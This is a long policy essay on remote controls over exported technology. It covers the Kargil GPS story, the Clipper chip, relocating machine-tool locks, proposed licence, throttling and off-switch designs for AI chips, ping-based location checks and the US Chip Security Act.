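In 1999 India fought Pakistani troops who had occupied mountain positions near Kargil in Kashmir. According to a popular story, the United States refused India access to GPS during the fighting, and India built its own satellite navigation system, NavIC, as a result. ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) presents this story as fact and gives no source.

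The story doesn't seem to have a primary source. Lele (2016), a former air force officer at a defence institute in New Delhi, told a reader who asked about it that no official information about any such denial was publicly available, only a few media mentions. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites Indian newspaper articles from 2014 and 2016, at least 15 years after the war.

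The story also fits badly with how the war went. Selective Availability can't have been the means, because *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) states that the government could apply it only worldwide. American forces had demonstrated some way of denying GPS regionally by May 2000, but Indian pilots had the signal over Kargil. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World*, the airpower analyst Ben Lambeth recounts that MiG-21 pilots bombed at night using stopwatches and GPS receivers. He credits much of the air force's improvement during the campaign to GPS-aided bombing.

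India may have asked for something else. In ThePrint's version, it wanted GPS to reveal where the Pakistani soldiers were, which GPS can't do because a receiver finds only its own position. The article that Inside GNSS cites uses a looser phrase, "vital satellite information". If India was refused satellite photographs or the more accurate military signal, that would fit the phrase, and the pilots' receivers would have kept working. This is a guess, and official papers may yet settle the matter.

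India's government approved its own satellite navigation system in May 2006, with independence as an explicit aim, according to eoPortal's *IRNSS (Indian Regional Navigational Satellite System)*. This was seven years after Kargil, a gap that doesn't rule out a connection but doesn't suggest a panic. India launched the first satellite in 2013. The Space Review's *NavIC* (2026) reports that six of the eleven navigation satellites India had launched failed wholly or partly, many of them because of faulty atomic clocks imported from Switzerland. Another clock failure in March 2026 left three working satellites, one fewer than a receiver needs to fix its position. Lele told ThePrint that India's armed forces rely on GPS and GLONASS. Two decades after the approval, India's main protection is having two foreign suppliers that are unlikely to cut it off at the same time.

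### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. The National Security Agency had designed it, and the first product to use it was an AT&T device that plugged into an ordinary phone. Nobody had to buy one, but the administration hoped that government purchases would make the chip a standard before stronger encryption without a government key became common.

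Each chip had its own permanent key, and the manufacturer's programming facility split a copy of it into two parts. One went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. Depositing keys with a third party is known as "escrow". Someone who saw only one part would still have to guess every digit of the key. For example, if the key began 1011 and the first part began with the random digits 0110, the second part would begin 1101. Combining the parts gives a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they match, which restores 1011.

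During a call, the chip also sent a packet containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. An investigator with legal authority for a wiretap would read the serial number, ask the two agencies for their parts of the chip's permanent key, and use the rebuilt key to recover the key for the call. Requiring two officials to cooperate before anyone could listen gave real protection against one corrupt employee, but little against the government itself, because both agencies answered to the president, for whom foreign users could not vote.

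Export rules added to the pressure on foreigners. American law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could readily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than about 40 bits, which allows around a trillion possible keys. Clipper used 80 bits, which allows a trillion times as many, and the administration promised quick export licences for products that contained it. A bank in Frankfurt that wanted strong American encryption would have found it easiest to buy a product with Clipper, whose keys the US government held.

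Federal agencies bought several thousand of the AT&T devices, but private demand was negligible, so the escrowed keys could decrypt few calls. In a Time/CNN poll in early 1994, 80 per cent of respondents opposed the Clipper chip after pollsters explained it. American diplomats spent the next few years seeking support abroad for key escrow in general. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it in its 1997 guidelines on encryption, and the European Commission was openly sceptical later that year. Nvidia has since cited Clipper as an argument against building remote controls into AI chips.

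Clipper had other handicaps, which make it hard to say how much the foreign holder of the keys mattered. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly. The AT&T device cost over $1,000, and in 1994 a researcher at AT&T's own laboratories published a weakness in the design. Above all, good encryption without escrow was already available, some of it free and some from companies outside the United States, so buyers gave up almost nothing by refusing Clipper. American software companies complained that the export rules meant to help Clipper were losing them foreign customers, and Washington lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

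### Machine tools that lock when moved

A computer-controlled machine tool that moves along five axes at once can cut the curved surfaces of turbine blades, but it can also make parts for missiles and for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Exporting countries therefore require a license to sell the most precise models abroad. In 1987, it emerged that Toshiba Machine had illegally supplied the Soviet Union with large milling machines suited to making submarine propellers. The sale caused political trouble for Japan, and angry members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio on the Capitol lawn.

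A licence names a user and an address, but a machine can last for decades and pass through several owners. Large Japanese makers, including DMG Mori, Mazak and Okuma, have therefore fitted some models with a device that detects when the machine has been moved. The machine then will not run until the owner contacts the maker or its dealer, who checks the new address and user against the export rules and unlocks the machine if both are acceptable.

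A private company controls the lock, acting under the export law of its home country. It uses the lock routinely, since any lawful move of a machine can trigger it. Factories still buy the machines. Owners and second-hand dealers complain, but mostly about delay, expense and the trouble of reaching the maker. No government seems to have started a machine-tool industry because of the locks. China has spent heavily on its own machine tools for years, but for broader industrial and defence reasons.

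The lock's narrow trigger probably explains much of this. The lock responds only when the machine is moved, which the owner controls and can plan for. A factory that leaves its machine in place can ignore the lock, and neither the maker nor its government can use it to stop a production line during a trade dispute. The narrow trigger also limits the lock's value for security, because a machine that stays in place will keep cutting even if its owner has switched from car parts to missile parts.

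Buyers also have practical reasons to accept the device. They need the maker anyway for spare parts and repairs, a moved machine usually needs realignment, and most machines don't move often. The evidence is thin because makers seldom publish how often they refuse to unlock a machine, and there would be little record of buyers who chose a rival brand to avoid the device. The case supports the modest conclusion that commercial buyers can tolerate a remote lock when its trigger is narrow and the holder usually agrees to unlock the machine.

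### What the four cases show together

Clipper was the only one of these controls that failed to find willing users, and the only one with good substitutes on the market from the start. India accepted the supervised Cray and the world accepted the degraded signal because their alternatives were much worse. This fits the inequality in the previous section, in which the value of the best substitute, W, strongly affects how much risk a state will bear. It is only weak confirmation, because nobody measured how likely these buyers thought a cut-off was.

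Buyers accepted controls without trusting whoever held them. India signed for its Cray and founded C-DAC within the same few months, and European governments used GPS while they were building Galileo. A government that sells AI chips with an off-switch should expect the larger buyers to take the chips and start work on replacements, so early sales are a poor guide to whether the arrangement will last.

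How long the seller's leverage lasts depends on how hard the technology is to copy. India's PARAM supercomputer took three years because C-DAC could buy processors on the open market and link them together. Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, took more than 14 years from its main funding decision to its first services. For most countries, AI chips are probably closer to Galileo in difficulty, and in one respect harder to replace. India could get around the limits on Cray supercomputers by buying ordinary chips, but a country trying to avoid locked AI chips may be unable to buy unlocked ones.

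The GPS case also shows that an assurance does much less to discourage a rival that already has satellites in orbit than it might have done at the planning stage. Washington ended the deliberate error in 2000 and designed it out of new satellites in 2007. By then the Europeans had spent five years developing Galileo and had contractors and budgets to defend, and the Chinese had been working on their own system for 13 years.

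Users seem to have worried more about what the holder might do next than about what it had already done. Selective Availability degraded everyone's signal for a decade without driving users away, because they knew how large the error was and could plan around it. The Europeans worried about a withdrawal that had never happened to them. In the Cray case, India most resented the human supervision, first the demand for American operators and then the refusal of entry to the computer room. An automatic lock would avoid such confrontations, but it would also leave the engineers with nobody to appeal to.

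Friends and rivals of the holder could face different limits on the same kind of product. Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that Washington also attached conditions when it approved a Cray for Israel, but allowed users to design aircraft on the machine. One American official who had opposed the sale called the conditions "just a fig leaf". China resisted American inspections of exported high-performance computers until 1998, and then agreed to them only with substantial restrictions. A dependent state will judge an off-switch partly by how the holder treats other buyers of the same product.

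These cases are not a fair sample, because people tend to remember the ones that ended in a quarrel or a national achievement, and to simplify them in the retelling. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by PARAM's own makers, says the programme began because the United States denied India a supercomputer, but omits the Cray that India bought and dedicated to the nation in 1989. The Kargil story began as newspaper reports and became accepted as fact in much the same way.

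As a made-up example of how far this could mislead, suppose governments attach limits to 100 exports and 10 of them provoke the buyer into building a rival product. If historians remember 8 of those 10 but only 5 of the 90 uneventful sales, 8 of the 13 remembered cases, or 62 per cent, will have produced a rival, although the true rate is 10 per cent. Relocation locks and Israel's Cray are among the uneventful majority, which few people outside the trade have heard of. But some failures also go unnoticed. A ministry that quietly chose an inferior computer to avoid foreign inspectors would have left no licence, dispute or newspaper story.

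## Licences and disabling circuits inside AI chips

An AI chip with a licence would stop on schedule unless someone far away kept renewing the licence, unlike the Japanese machine tools of the previous section, which keep running until somebody moves them. The policy debate about such chips began in January 2024, when two American think tanks published proposals ten days apart: CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* and RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. A few months earlier, the US Commerce Department had asked for technical ways to limit the training of large AI models and suggested that it might exempt chips with such limits from its export controls.

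### How a chip licence works

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) develops a minimal version called offline licensing. The chip doesn't need a constant connection, because a licence is a small file that the chip's owner can load when it arrives.

The scheme uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder of the off-switch keeps the private key, which creates signatures. The chip stores the public key, which can only check signatures, so an owner who copied everything on the chip still couldn't sign a licence. Each licence contains the number of the chip it is for, its own serial number and the amount of computation it allows, measured in ticks of the chip's clock. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> ticks, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion ticks a second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

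The chip then goes through four steps:

1. When it starts up, or has used up its last licence, it looks in its memory for a new one.
2. It checks that the signature matches the public key, that the licence carries the right chip number, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. The last check prevents an owner from using a licence twice.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
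4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it sends an error message and does no more work.

In RAND's version, as Ansari describes it, a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A data centre with 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Intel has already used the basic idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence.

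### What a 30-day licence lets the holder do

Suppose the company in Jakarta has 9,000 chips on 30-day licences and renews 300 of them each day. If the American holder stops signing on 1 March, 300 chips will stop working that day and each day after, so the company will have lost 3,000 by the end of 10 March and all of them by the end of 30 March. The holder can say that the applications are under review without announcing a decision, and Indonesia may have to guess whether the delay is meant as a threat or caused by a backlog.

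Supporters of licences reject the comparison with a kill switch. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) states that offline licensing "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that its authors don't want one. They are right that the issuer can't cancel a licence already in the chip, but this protects the chip's user only until the licence expires. When the debate began, Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, reported CNAS's view that a government or international regulator could cut off access to AI training by refusing to renew licences.

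The reasons for refusing a licence can be broad. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls licensing a "controllable pause button", proposes letting the authority act if a chip moved to a prohibited country, had links to a forbidden user or came under new export controls. If Washington changed its export rules, the Jakarta company could lose the use of its chips without having done anything.

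A failure of the signing service would have the same effect on chips as a refusal to renew their licences. If every customer renewed at the last moment, a three-day failure would stop a tenth of all licensed chips in the world, including American ones, and a 30-day failure would stop all of them. Renewing a week early would protect customers from failures of up to a week. Chips that kept running when no licence arrived would protect them completely, but a smuggler could then keep a chip running by unplugging the network cable.

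Owners could also protect themselves by keeping spare licences. Petrie considers this a loophole, because a stockpile would keep chips running after a regulator had ordered a halt. He suggests that regulators ask for proof that old licences have been used before issuing more. A safety regulator would therefore want to stop Indonesia from building up the reserve that would reassure it.

### Four designs compared

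The licence Petrie proposed in 2024 would run in firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Petrie guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, and that chips could have it within a year. Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the main features it needed already, since the chip runs only firmware with an approved signature and blocks a return to older versions. An update could also add licensing to chips already sold. Petrie suggested requiring owners by law to install the update, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Buyers who paid for unrestricted chips might therefore have to accept licensing later.

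Petrie wanted a regulator to decide on licences, because a manufacturer might approve doubtful customers to avoid bad publicity. But the manufacturer would also control the off-switch, since it signs the firmware and could change how the lock works.

A lock built into the chip's circuitry would be harder to remove. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's operation, such as a junction that routes data left or right. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the holder of the signing key, and it keeps working only if it receives the holder's signature on that number. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without permission, someone would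 have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

Petrie chose a switch that stops the chip by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. This makes honest owners very dependent on the signing service. Each block's allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on, so after a blackout in Jakarta the data centre would need new signatures from California before it could restart. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a reserve if the network fails.

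In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing chips down instead. They object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Their circuits would restrict the chip's access to its own fast memory. In simulations of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, cutting one shared memory to an eighth of its size slowed the calculations for reading a prompt by 80 per cent and hardly affected those for writing the answer. Making the same memory respond eight times more slowly instead slowed the writing calculations and hardly affected the reading ones. The chip settled at its new speed in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

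Slowing chips would do less harm than a shutdown to a hospital that runs on them, but it would also let whoever controls the switch apply pressure gradually. Washington could cut Indonesia's AI performance by 10 per cent one week and 20 per cent the next. Engineers there might spend the first week looking for a fault, because the design hides the control from all software on the machine so that a rogue AI can't reach it. Ma and Forzani consider two triggers, one of which is a signed command from a trusted authority. The chips' owner might be able to block that command, but whoever controls the switch could get around this by slowing any chip whose licence had run out.

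The fourth design is a cap on fast connections between chips, which could prevent the training of the largest models without affecting most other uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes two versions. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assigns chips to a group and allows fast connections only within it. After the sale, the holder of the off-switch has little left to withdraw, although the chips' owner may need the holder's help to replace a broken one. With an "adjustable cap", each chip regularly checks how many others it may exchange data with, and only an authorised body can change that number. If that body lowered the cap from 10,000 to 8, a cluster of 10,000 chips would be split into 1,250 clusters of 8.

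CNAS prefers limits that the exporter can update, because training methods change faster than hardware. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, so a fixed limit could soon be useless. But an exporter that can update the limit also has an off-switch for large-scale AI work.

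The table applies the four questions from the first section to each design. The readiness ratings follow Ansari's April 2026 survey, in which "near-term" means a design needs engineering work but no fundamental research, and "speculative" means it is only a concept.

| Design | Who holds it | What can trigger it | How fast | What the buyer can see and undo | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | The regulator that signs, and the chipmaker through its firmware | Any reason to refuse renewal | When the current licence runs out | Sees that no licence came, but perhaps not why; a new one restarts the chip | Near-term on existing security features; needs research to resist a state |
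| Embedded off-switches | Whoever has the private key | Any reason to refuse renewal | Hours or days, or at the next power cut | The same | Needs research; no working prototype |
| Remote slowing | Undecided | A signed command, or a detector on the chip | Almost at once | May mistake it for a fault; the holder can reverse it | Needs research; tested in simulation |
| Fixed cluster limit | The chipmaker, at the factory | Nothing after the sale | In force from the start | Knows the limit before buying; can't remove it | Speculative |
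| Adjustable cluster limit | Whoever may change the cap | Any reason to lower it | At the chip's next check | Notices that the cluster has broken up; the holder can reverse it | Speculative |

None of these designs gives the buyer a way to contest a refusal. Petrie's 2025 paper does not specify how authorisation decisions would be made, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as possible decision-makers. A chip can check whether a signature is genuine but not whether a refusal was fair, so a right of appeal would have to come from a law or treaty.

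### Is the main objection political?

Ansari concludes that the main objection to disabling chips remotely is "political, not technical". Advanced chips come from a few countries, so the power to switch them off would give those countries, above all the United States, leverage that many others would refuse to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which advocates often cite as a model, works with the consent of its member states and can't shut down reactors remotely. Ansari rates the engineering as needing research and the politics one step lower, as "speculative". Three technical objections might still overturn the conclusion that the main obstacle is political: the time remote disablement would take, tampering by owners and the theft of signing keys.

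The early timetables now look optimistic. The estimate of 18 months to four years in the first section dates from CNAS's report of January 2024, and Petrie's firmware was supposed to take a year. The 2025 survey still described research on licensing hardware as "nascent", and there was no working prototype when Ansari wrote in April 2026. Difficulty may not be the only reason for the delay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that tightening the security of an AI chip can mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, which its maker has commercial reasons to avoid. The maker has even less reason to hurry if it expects customers to dislike a lock.

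Older chips would also stay in use. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a significant part of the world's computing power would remain outside any such scheme during a long transition. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip had a lock, half of that computing power would be locked after ten months and seven-eighths after 30. But the unlocked eighth would still equal today's total, enough to train anything that people can train now. The delay therefore matters more for safety than for a buyer worried about coercion, because the buyer's newest and most valuable chips would be locked.

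Tampering is a problem because the owner has the chip and plenty of time to work on it. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting would mostly fail against good versions of existing security features. Well-funded private groups could do more. States with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the lock on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would cost too much. The greater danger is therefore a state that secretly weakens the design before manufacture. Ansari thinks a lock is good enough if it makes cheating more expensive than complying for the first two groups and leaves evidence that inspectors can find when a state cheats.

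Rohlf (2024), a security researcher who reviewed the CNAS and RAND proposals, was less hopeful. If all the chips shared one software flaw, whoever found it could unlock them all cheaply. Rohlf expected a determined adversary to find any flaw, and concluded that a lock would have to be nearly perfect to remain useful. That is a serious objection to using locks against a hostile state, but a lock too weak to stop a secret weapons programme could still put pressure on law-abiding customers. A bank in Jakarta, for example, would risk its warranty and its future supply if it interfered with its own chips.

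The damage from a stolen key depends on the scheme's design. A thief with the private key for a licence scheme could sign unlimited licences to unlock every chip that accepted the key, but couldn't make a chip stop, so the loss would fall on the key's rightful holder. In a scheme that works by command, such as remote slowing, a thief with the command key could slow chips around the world. A stolen firmware key might be worse still, because it would let the thief replace the lock with their own software.

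The greatest danger to buyers of licensed chips is that the private key might be destroyed. Nobody could then sign a licence, and the chips would stop for good. Petrie's 2025 design fixes the public key in the circuitry, so the manufacturer can't issue a new pair of keys for chips it has already sold. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, which reduce the risk of losing the key but create more places to steal it from. Using a different key for each batch of chips would limit the damage from loss or theft.

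Ansari's judgement is therefore strongest for the firmware licence, which seems buildable with known techniques. It is premature for the embedded circuits, because nobody has shown that thousands of locks on one chip would work reliably or survive a determined attack. But money and time could reduce most of the technical problems, whereas the political problem would remain even if the lock were perfect. Better security would make the political problem slightly worse, because the buyer would lose any hope of removing the lock in an emergency. The main exception is a design that needs several countries to sign, and in April 2026 Ansari knew of no detailed plan for one.

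### Would locks replace export bans?

Proponents answer the political objection by pointing out that the United States already restricts ch_ip exports, but crudely. CNAS's December paper argues that American controls cover whole countries because officials can't tell who has a chip after export or what it is doing. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then sent the chips to China. The US government usually responds to such cases by restricting more countries, which also punishes honest buyers there. The controls must keep growing even without smuggling, because better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a dangerous model.

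If a smuggled chip stopped working when its licence ran out, officials would have less reason to refuse the original sale. Petrie likewise told manufacturers that the locks might let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to turn away. In January 2024, CNAS suggested that the government promise chip companies access to export markets in return for building the locks. The government might agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its usual refusals for lower-risk customers in China. A country that can't buy advanced chips at all could gain from buying locked ones, even if they ran for only three years before a dispute.

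A country that can already buy advanced chips would be accepting a new control in return for keeping the access it has. The December paper proposes that approved security features should protect chips from *new* restrictions, and gives the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples. At the time, Washington normally approved sales of advanced chips to both. Under the proposal, it would keep approving chips that could verify their location and would normally refuse those that couldn't. CNAS thought the requirements might later include licences and cluster limits. In the second section's inequality, the threat to refuse ordinary chips lowers W, the value of the best alternative without a lock, and so makes a risky offer acceptable.

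The 2025 survey concedes the most to the sceptics, although its contributors favour developing these mechanisms. They think confidence in the locks might have to be "extremely high" before governments rolled back their export controls, and that governments would probably still want several layers of defence. They find it more realistic that locks could keep the controls from being extended to more countries. This would help Indonesia only if the United States would otherwise have restricted exports to it, and the Indonesian government would have no way to check that.

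American legislation has so far leaned towards adding technical controls while keeping the legal ones. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require security mechanisms such as location checks, but not an off-switch, on advanced chips that already fall under export controls. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether measures of this kind would preserve the world's trust in American technology.

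The bargain would also be hard to enforce, because Washington could withdraw an exemption with a new rule, while the lock would stay in the chips for as long as the buyer used them. CNAS's January report lists as an advantage that governments could have the features installed early and leave them unused until a new threat appeared. A buyer would then have to accept the lock before knowing what rules it would be used to enforce. Washington's commitment would be more believable if it first lifted an existing restriction for locked chips and kept it lifted through one or two trade disputes.

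## Location checks on AI chips and China's reaction

A location check is a milder control than a chip licence, because the chip keeps running whatever the result. It is also much closer to becoming American law, and Nvidia already plans to require a version of it from some foreign customers. China objected as early as July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that Americans could track the company's chips and shut them down from abroad, although nobody had produced evidence of a shutdown function.

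### How signal delay limits distance

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times the signed reply. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. The server must be in a known place and outside the chip owner's control.

Most internet traffic runs through glass fibre, where light travels about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in China, whose nearest province, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A cautious regulator might allow for a radio link, because radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometres a millisecond.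 That would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still excludes China.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. A second server elsewhere narrows the area further, because the chip must be within range of both.

An owner can delay a chip's reply to a server to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner. That is why the think tank IAPS preferred this timing method to GPS in its 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS acknowledged that timing is much less precise than GPS, but considered it harder to fake and precise enough for export enforcement. The method also depends on where the servers are. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in little more than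 a millisecond to show that a chip had not crossed the border.

IAPS thought that software alone could check chips' locations, and that it would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group linked to the Center for AI Safety, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024. By that estimate, 20 to 28 smuggled chips were worth $1 million.

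### What a location check can't show

The most serious gap is that a ping doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the location check in either case. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia instead of smuggling chips.

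Timing can't identify a building either. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Jakarta company could move its chips to a competitor across town without anyone noticing. The CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, which is still accurate enough to tell Jakarta from Shenzhen.

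The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server through fibre. But if the smuggler had extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the replies for the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it had measured before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

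A chip that stops responding to location checks may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be broken or in a secure facility with no internet connection. IAPS wanted a central register alongside the checks because the regulator needs to know which chips should be responding, and someone then has to go and look for the missing ones.

### The CSET study

In October 2026, CSET published a comparison of five ways to find out where exported chips are: visits by inspectors, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the layout of the network around the chip, or the timing of pings. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote the study with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

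To pass, a location-check method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. The study recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency, at first let companies use any method that passes.

The researchers compared the cost of the two methods that did, inspections and pings, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That makes sense because an inspector has to travel to each site, and the result may be out of date the next day. The smuggler in the previous section who fooled inspectors in Malaysia would have had more trouble evading nightly checks by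 a server.

The result is strong for the conditions the researchers modelled, but running the simulation 10 million times adds less certainty than it seems to, because any way of cheating that the simulation leaves out is missing from every run. Feldgoise said that pings had serious limitations and that inspectors would still be useful for following up suspicious cases. The checks would produce leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter.

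The current amount of smuggling is uncertain. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and researchers base their estimates partly on these. The true total is twice the known amount if these schemes account for half of the trade, and ten times if they account for a tenth. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also recounts a Bloomberg report of a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

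### The Chip Security Act

Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. According to CSIS, exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that somebody had diverted or tampered with a chip.

In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower and more flexible version of the Chip Security Act. The mechanism for checking a chip's location could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds qualified. The options included audits at the buyer's site, attestations by companies, and pings. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in this version with those in the original bill.

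| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requiring stronger mechanisms | Commerce "shall" do so | Commerce "may" do so, within two years of the study |

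Stronger mechanisms might therefore take four years to arrive, or never arrive. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, suspects that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines. Rehman also objects to the text's "periodic" audits and argues that they should be unannounced, since an owner who knows the date can move the evidence.

The industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting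 by MIT Technology Review, includes his account. The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the account rests on Foster, who wants the bill to pass. But according to the CAIS Action Fund, Nvidia had publicly described such software as "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia has since built some.

A House amendment of June 2026 loosened the text again. The March text made it compulsory to report failed checks, but under the new wording the final rule "may include" such a duty (House Rules Committee, 2026). The amendment also calls for flexibility in countries where the checks conflict with privacy laws or with data-localisation laws, which keep certain data inside the country. This is a small concession to dependent states, since it recognises that their laws might apply to chips on their soil.

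In July the act was grouped with two others, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, for inclusion in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including the chip measures in the defence bill. He had not publicly supported them before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the final lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Leaders expected to release the text within days, although Congress would still have to vote on it. Congress has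 passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law as part of this one. Faisal summarises the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that pings will remain one option among several.

### Whether a location check can disable anything

Supporters of the act say it has nothing to do with off-switches. The CAIS Action Fund says a chip running location software would keep working normally even after someone moved it to a forbidden country. The software would measure a signal's travel time and could not read the owner's data or models. Companies would hold the results and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rejects comparisons with Clipper, whose special hardware gave the government access to private communications.

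This is right about the ping itself, but the group goes too far when it claims that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes says that nobody may interpret the act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area.) The Commerce Department could not use the act to demand a kill switch, but the passage would not stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from demanding one in another law.

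Foster intends to propose such a law. According to Newsroom America, it would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, and a chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This would be an off-switch of the kind that Petrie and others designed. A foreign government that heard a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act promise a kill switch for next year would have some reason to doubt the assurance that location checks will not lead to further controls.

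Supporters stress that location checks need only a software update. That can also worry a buyer, because on many existing chips a simple licence might need only a software update too. If the owner controls the software and can read its code, as supporters propose, the owner can refuse a later version with more powers, at least until the manufacturer requires that version for support.

Even if a location check can't disable a chip, its results can be used to cut off a buyer. If the Jakarta company's chips failed their checks, Washington could refuse the company's next export licence and Nvidia could withhold repairs. Buyers therefore need to know the consequences of a failed check, which the act leaves largely to existing export law.

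### The November 2026 rule

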